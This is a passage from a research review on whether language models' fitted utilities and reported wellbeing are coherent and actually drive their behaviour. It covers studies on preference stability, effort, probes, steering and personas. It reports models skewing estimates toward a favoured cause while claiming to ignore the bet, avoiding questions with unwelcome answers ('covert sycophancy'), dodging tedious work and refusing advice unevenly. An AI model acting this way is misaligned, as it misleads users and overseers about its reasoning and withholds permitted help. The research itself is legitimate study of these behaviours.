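Hung did this work in a short research sprint in August 2026. The main results cover only five of the eight models because Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 3 gave too many unusable answers. Claude refused 18.4% of the questions and answered zero to every exchange-rate question that Hung could score. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the analysis, although 96% of its exchange rates were also zero. Hung rescaled each model's scores to have the same spread in every format, so Gemini's few nonzero answers may have had a large influence. But this can't explain the main result, since the share that depends on the format stays above 80% whichever format we leave out.

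The 87.6% also excludes any preferences that the models share. If all of them preferred engaging work to shutdown in every format, this would not count towards either variance. By the same calculation, about 62% of the variance in the shared preferences depended on the format, which is still a lot, but about 38% did not.

### Measures that agree more as models grow

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) present the main evidence on the other side in *AI Wellbeing*. They work largely at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that also led *Utility Engineering*. They tested 56 models, according to the center's *New Research on AI Wellbeing*, and found that decision utility, experienced utility and the models' self-reports agreed more closely in larger models. They take no position on whether the models are conscious. By "functional wellbeing" they mean that a model behaves as though some things are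 good for it and others bad.

Ren and colleagues scored common types of conversation. Some of the scores are:

| Type of conversation | Score |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 |
| Coding | +0.70 |
| Legal and compliance tasks | +0.13 |
| Nonsensical input | −0.04 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| A user trying to get round the model's safety rules | −1.63 |

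Unlike von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, these scores are meant to have a meaningful zero, so that coding counts as good for the model and tedious tasks count as bad, not just worse than coding. A small error in the estimated zero could misclassify conversations that score close to it. If the true zero were 0.2 higher, for example, legal work would count as a bad experience. To support their estimate, Ren and colleagues report that models try to end bad experiences when they can.

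Ren and colleagues also created "euphorics", texts and images designed to make a model choose them over other things. They optimised these inputs only on forced choices, but the inputs also improved the models' self-reports and made their replies more positive. They take this as evidence that the measures reflect one underlying quantity. A simpler explanation is that models respond to cheerful input with cheerful output. One of the texts describes warm sunlight, children's laughter and fresh bread, and includes the words "happy, content, at peace". The images look like noise to people, but models describe them as showing kittens and smiley faces.

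The methods are also less independent than the Kibble balance and the silicon sphere. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) points out that two of the three key measures rely on self-report or forced choice, and argues that Ren and colleagues' concept of wellbeing is too broad for safety work. Two measures that both involve asking a model what it prefers could agree because the questions are similar, as forced choice and self-prediction did in Hung's data.

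Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared methods that have less in common. They asked models about their preferences, then observed where the models went in a virtual environment and which conversation topics they chose. The models' stated preferences reliably correlated with their behaviour, but more closely in some models and conditions than others, and changes to the set-up altered the responses. Tagliabue and Dung are unsure whether they measured welfare, but that doubt does not affect the correlation.

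### How both sets of results can hold

The researchers' choice of outcomes explains some of the conflict. Almost any sensible ranking puts an asteroid impact below a kayak, and a list with many such easy comparisons will produce high agreement. Suppose 50 outcomes fall into ten groups of five, from terrible to wonderful, and a change of context reverses the order inside every group but not the order of the groups. The rank correlation between the two contexts would still be 0.98. So Trhlik and colleagues' average of 0.96 is compatible with large changes in the order of similar outcomes. We can probably trust the ranking to show whether a model prefers a fall in poverty to a kayak, but the relative value of lives in two countries depends on the small differences that change with context.

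The standards of agreement also differ. Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles among three outcomes at a time, usually far apart. A ladder has six steps, all between close neighbours, and a reversal at any step makes it fail. If each step had an 8.5% chance of a reversal, independently of the others, only 0.915⁶, or about 59%, of the curves would pass, which is GPT-5.4's score with reasoning. A model could get more than nine in ten of these small comparisons right and still look incoherent on this test.

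The range of models matters too. *Utility Engineering* tested models ranging from one with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to GPT-4o, and some of the smallest may have struggled to understand the questions. Coherence could rise steeply over that range and then level off or vary with training, which would fit the GPT-5.4 results. Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models have similar utilities. Hung's five remaining models are all capable, so their preferences may differ little, and the format would then account for most of the differences that are left.

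Ren and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Hung's, but the choice of outcomes may again explain some of the difference. Hung also calculated a generalisability coefficient for each outcome. The four outcomes about the quality of the model's work and conversations, which are closest to those in *AI Wellbeing*, average 0.56. The other three groups, which include shutdown, restrictions and memory, each average below 0.3. Among individual outcomes, human oversight scored 0.89 and accepting criticism 0.77, while deleting the model's weights and losing its memory between conversations both scored 0. Models may respond fairly consistently to things that happen in a conversation but not to the prospect of being deleted.

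This reconciliation doesn't support every claim. If an exchange rate changes when a model writes a school essay instead of a video script, then "ten American lives for one Japanese life" describes GPT-4o's answers to one kind of question, and we can't assume it would make the same trade elsewhere. No one has yet shown that the closer agreement in larger models extends to measures as different as forced choices and trade-offs for points. Ren and colleagues' 56 models would be a good set to test, because Hung's sample was too small to show whether the agreement grows with model size.

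## Whether fitted utilities predict and cause what language models do

All the utility functions in the previous section came from asking language models what they would prefer, so they may only summarize how models answer such questions. If the realist reading is right, the utilities should also predict other behaviour, such as how hard a model works for an outcome, and changing them should change that behaviour.

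### Advice, refusals and test scores

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five frontier models to choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, and turned the choices into a ranking. In separate conversations, they asked the same models which of two recipients a user should give money to. Each model's advice closely matched its ranking, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. But asking which recipient a model prefers is nearly the same as asking which one a user should donate to, and a model could answer both questions from the recipients' general reputations.

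Refusals are more informative, because a refusal answers neither question. The models often declined to advise, so the researchers repeated each request until they got an answer, up to 100 times. In all five models, requests about less-preferred recipients took more attempts. In three models, the reasons given for refusing also varied with the recipient's rank. When the recipient was in the top quarter of the model's rankings, refusals almost always described the decision as personal. When the recipient was in the bottom quarter, only 51% to 61% did, and more of them cited a need to stay neutral.

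Preferences had much less effect on how well the models performed tasks. Slama and colleagues gave them thousands of reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would help a user win money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. Even in the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most-preferred. The researchers found no effect on harder tasks that required tools, but they tested only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect. Training models to be helpful may override their preferences, or the preferences may be shallow associations that produce a consistent ranking but not a goal.

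### Prizes that did not improve the work

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a more direct test on seven models. They first used the Thurstonian method to fit utilities to each model's choices among policies and among numbers of people or animals saved. These utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiments, the models ranked elephants above cockroaches, but also people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe.

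Zhou and Ackerman then entered the models in imaginary competitions to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Each model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three language models picked the better version without seeing the promised outcomes. The researchers used the same procedure to compare other changes to the prompt.

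| First version | Second version | How often the first won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks high | Prize the model ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Prize that funds something harmful | No prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

If the quality of the work follows a bell curve, the 76.8% win rate for a plea for effort corresponds to a difference of 0.73 on a standard scale. The top of the interval for preferred prizes, 53.6%, corresponds to 0.09. So even on this generous estimate, a better prize improved the work about an eighth as much as the plea did.

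Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. The plea improved the models' work, so they were not already doing their best. Larger gaps in utility between the two prizes did not produce larger differences in quality. Letting the models reason before writing essays did not help either. The work was no better when the models could save 1,000 people than when nothing was at stake.

The last row of the table shows that the models' work got worse when winning would fund something harmful, even after the researchers removed outright refusals, so the models did not simply ignore the prizes. But the researchers chose these causes because developers had probably trained models to oppose them. The result may therefore reflect a learned reluctance to help with harm, and it doesn't show that the fitted utilities had any effect.

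### Whether a preference has to motivate

People can have preferences that don't affect how well they work. A professional translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. The comparison with language models is imperfect, because the translator is presumably already working carefully, while the models improved when asked.

Decision theory suggests another explanation. Suppose that winning is worth 100 units more to a model than losing, and that extra effort costs it 1 unit. The effort is worthwhile only if

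(increase in the chance of winning) × 100 > 1,

which means that it must raise the chance by more than one percentage point. A model that treats the competition as fiction, or sees no connection between its effort and the judges' verdict, has no reason to try harder, however much it values the prize. Zhou and Ackerman did not measure these beliefs, so their result doesn't prove that the preferences are missing.

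But the outcomes in the original questions were just as imaginary as the prizes. If models disregard imaginary outcomes when they work, the fitted utilities may describe only how they answer hypothetical questions. The as-if reading also has a problem, because how hard to work is a choice, and a function that predicted 94.4% of one kind of choice was almost useless for predicting this one.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the usual methods do not find desires that motivate models the way similar preferences might motivate an animal, and that apparently misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. Experiments on other behaviour suggest caution about the safety conclusion. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money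 to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models shifted their estimates towards the good cause. In one case, the good cause would receive the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and kept revising downwards until it reached 36 million, while insisting that it was ignoring the bet.

In another test, models rated 100 leisure activities and were later asked to choose randomly between two of them for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's picks correlated with its ratings at 0.82. When it could look up the exact time and use the digits to choose, the correlation was still 0.53, because it often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. The models may have been choosing what they thought was best for the friends, which Betley and colleagues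 consider less likely but could not rule out.

They also measured persistence, which is closer to effort. They told three models to send bitcoin to various recipients with a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts. Models tried more often when they had said they liked the recipient, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are imprecise because there were fewer than twenty recipients.

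Models may act on an outcome when they can see how to bring it about. This could explain the different results, because moving an estimate across a threshold decides where the money goes, while improving a sentence in an essay has an uncertain effect on the judges. But the models also differed, since Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models. Giving the same models both tasks, with the same outcomes at stake, would help show which difference matters.

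### Making models do what they choose

A model that says it prefers writing metaphors to sorting words normally doesn't have to do either task. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose a task and then start on it in the same reply.

In the first experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or 40. Three tasks were tedious (sorting words alphabetically, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Comparing tedious and creative tasks that need equally long answers separates a dislike of tedium from a general preference for brevity. More capable models tended more strongly to choose the shorter version specifically when the work was tedious. Developers have little reason to train models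 to avoid tedious work, since many customers want AI to do it.

In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and they strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. The fitted scores imply that, other things being equal, a model would choose such a question over one without an unwelcome answer only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy", which implies a motive, but a model might also avoid such questions because they are hard to answer well. Each model labelled the questions itself, and the models agreed only moderately about the labels.

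The models' favourite category was "leisure". To create it, the researchers let models write whatever they liked, then invented questions that would call for similar answers. Most of the free writing was contemplative, on subjects such as memory and attention. Nearly every model preferred the invented questions to real ones from Quora. The models' free writing thus predicted their choices between questions, although the invented questions may also have been better written, and models prefer well-written questions.

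In experiments where models actually had to start tasks, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, which supports the main finding of *Utility Engineering*. For the questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67. Part of this correlation came from weaker models that tended to choose options by their position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for questions, but only −0.25 and not statistically significant in a third experiment, which used tasks from different occupations. Wang and colleagues prefer the original figures because, as they rightly point out, a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. But choosing by position is little evidence of how much a model likes either task.

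### Stated interests and rooms full of letters

Tagliabue and Dung placed three Claude models in a virtual building with four rooms of letters to answer, to check whether the models' behaviour matched their stated preferences. One room held letters on the topics the model had said it would most like to discuss. The others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. In some sessions, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost 2. In others, the model earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the criticism room. The table shows the share of letters each model read in its favourite room. A model with no preference would read 25% of its letters there.

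| Model | Free exploration | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42.0% | 36.4% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.7% | 27.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.0% | 27% | 19% |

When exploration was free, two models' stated interests clearly predicted their behaviour. Paying Sonnet 4 coins to visit the room of criticism drew it away from the topics it had said it liked. Such trades could show how much each topic was worth to a model if the coins had a known value, but Tagliabue and Dung never told the models what the coins were for. The models may have learned from games that coins are good to have, much as the model in the maze picked up useless keys.

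Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied 24 models and found that the correlation between the values models endorse and the choices they make depends on how researchers ask the questions. They warn that when a model is forced to pick one of two answers, its choices reflect both its preferences and the format of the question.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether models' answers to direct questions predict their choices in games. The researchers used the answers to estimate how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. They then used these estimates to predict the model's choices in the last round of each game, when there were no later rounds to plan for. The predictions and choices differed most clearly in the weight on the model's own payoff.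 Errors in the weights on the partner's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the model.

Such predictions can also fail because researchers are wrong about the probabilities a model assigns. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore ask for a model's probabilities as well as its decisions. Suppose a model recommends treatment once it puts the chance of illness at 20% or more. At that threshold, 0.2 times the harm of missing an illness equals 0.8 times the harm of needless treatment, so the model acts as if missing an illness were four times as bad. Researchers can then check whether this ratio matches the model's answers about the two harms. According to Wang and colleagues, this work found only moderate coherence.

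### Reading a preference from inside the model

Researchers can look inside a language model by recording its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from those numbers. In a model with only two activations, x₁ and x₂, it might be

predicted utility = 3x₁ − x₂ + 0.5.

Activations of 0.4 and 0.2 would give a predicted utility of 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.5. The weights 3 and −1 also define a direction in which x₁ rises three units for every unit x₂ falls. Steering means adding a small multiple of such a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding a tenth of this one changes the activations to 0.7 and 0.1, which raises the predicted utility to 2.5. The predicted utility has to rise because of how it is calculated, but the model's choices may not change.

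*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) fitted utilities to two open models' choices among thousands of tasks, then trained probes to predict those utilities from the models' activations. On tasks not used for training, the predictions correlated at 0.87 with Gemma-3-27B's utilities and at 0.94 with Qwen-3.5-122B's. The probes also worked on topics left out of training, and did better than probes trained on a separate program's representations of the text's content alone.

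The researchers then steered Gemma while it chose between two tasks, adding the probe's direction at the words describing one task and subtracting it at the words describing the other. The model chose a given task between about 1% and 99% of the time, depending on the sign and strength of the steering. Random directions of the same size had no effect. Activity along the probe's direction can therefore cause choices as well as predict them, although it may influence choices less when the model isn't being steered.

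Language models can also adopt personas, characters with their own manner and preferences. When Gemma played its usual persona, a helpful assistant, its probe scored harmless tasks an average of 4.52 higher than harmful ones. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the harmful tasks scored 1.15 higher. The comparison probe, which read only the text, still scored the harmless tasks higher. The direction read by Gemma's probe steered choices under every persona tested, and it seemed to make the evil character more evil on open-ended questions.

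The personas therefore seem to share a scale more than a set of values. The direction helps to represent how attractive an option is to the character the model is playing, and the prompt can change which options are attractive. The scale is only partly shared, since a probe trained on one persona remains biased towards that persona's preferences. Gilg and colleagues also looked for preferences that persist across personas, as one might expect if a single agent were behind all of them, and found no clear sign of any. Their result supports realism about utilities within a persona, but not the idea that each model has one stable utility function.

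### Good and bad states that leave no trace in the text

Steering a model while it chooses might change its answer without changing anything like an evaluation, so Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, switched the steering off before the model chose. They obtained a direction for valence (how good or bad a state is) by comparing activations for passages about states such as serenity and dread.

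In their main experiment, a model without steering first writes short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. The researchers then run the same text through the model again, adding positive or negative valence only while it processes the passages about one zone. The model stores intermediate results from this reading in its key-value cache, a kind of working memory. Finally, with steering off, the model states which zone it would prefer to continue in. Because the text is identical in every condition, any difference in the stated preference must come from the stored results.

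In five of seven open models, positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, negative steering made it less likely, and stronger steering had a larger effect. Steering along random directions had much smaller effects. Gemma-3-27B was one of the two models without a robust effect, although Gilg and colleagues had controlled its choices almost completely. The two methods may pick out different directions, or an evaluation may affect Gemma's choice while it is active but not be stored reliably for later.

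Berg and Kaiser also tested OLMo-2-32B, whose developers published versions from several stages of training. The base version, which had only learned to predict text, showed almost no effect. The effect grew mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The valence direction hardly changed. So the base version already distinguished good states from bad ones, and preference training seems to have connected that distinction to the model's choices.

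When the researchers rewrote the passages to describe visits by someone called Maya, steering her visits changed the model's choice by about as much as steering its own visits had. Steering Maya's visits also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. The model seems to have stored the valence as a fact about the place ("this zone is good") more than as a memory of how it felt there. A valence stored this way is enough for a utility that guides choice, but it is weak evidence for experienced utility.

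In a final experiment, OLMo could use one tool to apply the steering and another to remove it, without knowing what either one did to its state. It removed strong negative steering on about 35% of turns, positive steering on 4% to 5%, and random steering on about 7%. But it did not apply positive steering to itself significantly more often than when the researchers had imposed none. An agent that only tried to maximize valence would both remove negative steering and apply positive steering, unless its utility curve was nearly flat above neutral. The negative steering was also active when the model decided whether to remove it, so the steering itself may have directly triggered the removal.

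### Reported feelings and choices about money

If models' reports of their feelings measure the utilities behind their choices, the reports should help predict those choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate, from −50 to 50, how they would feel about winning or losing amounts between £0.20 and £12. The models also chose between sure amounts and gambles.

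For gains or for losses, the ratings roughly followed a power curve,

rating = β × (amount)^ρ,

where β sets the overall size of the ratings and ρ their shape. When gpt-5-nano rated each amount in a separate conversation, ρ was about 0.2, so that winning £10 rated only about 1.6 times as high as winning £1. When it rated all the amounts together, ρ was 0.98, and £10 rated about 9.5 times as high. Both sets of ratings put larger wins higher, but they give very different gaps between them. The model's feelings about money thus have no single curve for a utility function to match.

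In separate conversations, eight of nine models also gave gains more intense ratings than equal losses, the opposite of what prospect theory suggests. This asymmetry largely disappeared from their choices. Marks and Vollberg found that a model's own ratings did not reliably predict its choices better than the amounts of money did, except for Kimi K2.5 when it could see its earlier answers. That advantage disappeared when the researchers fitted a separate monetary utility curve to each simulated participant. The method can work, since Caroline Charpentier and colleagues found in 2016 that people's ratings of their feelings did improve predictions of their choices.

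### Comparison with the evidence from animals

Researchers have far more control over a language model than over a monkey. They can record every activation, repeat a conversation thousands of times and compare the same model before and after a stage of training. The electric current in the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex biased their choices in a predicted direction, while steering shifted Gemma's choices almost entirely from one task to the other. The evidence that an internal signal can cause choices is at least as strong for models as for monkeys.

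The evidence from animals is stronger in other ways. Stauffer and colleagues found the slope of monkeys' utility curves in dopamine responses without training a formula to predict it. Gilg and colleagues trained their probe to match the utilities, so its accuracy shows that the model contains the information but not that it normally uses it to choose. The monkeys' utility curves are also scaled in millilitres of a drink that thirsty animals will work for. For language models, the link between fitted utility and effort is the weakest part of the evidence. Researchers could test that link directly by using steering to raise the value the model internally assigns to a prize, then checking whether the essay improves.

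Changing preferences alone are no reason to doubt an internal value signal. The monkeys' neurons tracked changes in preference from session to session, much as Gemma's probe tracked the evil persona's preferences. But each monkey was still the same animal choosing between the same kinds of juice, whereas a short prompt gave Gemma a different character with partly opposite preferences. A utility measured in a language model therefore needs to be labeled with the character that was answering.
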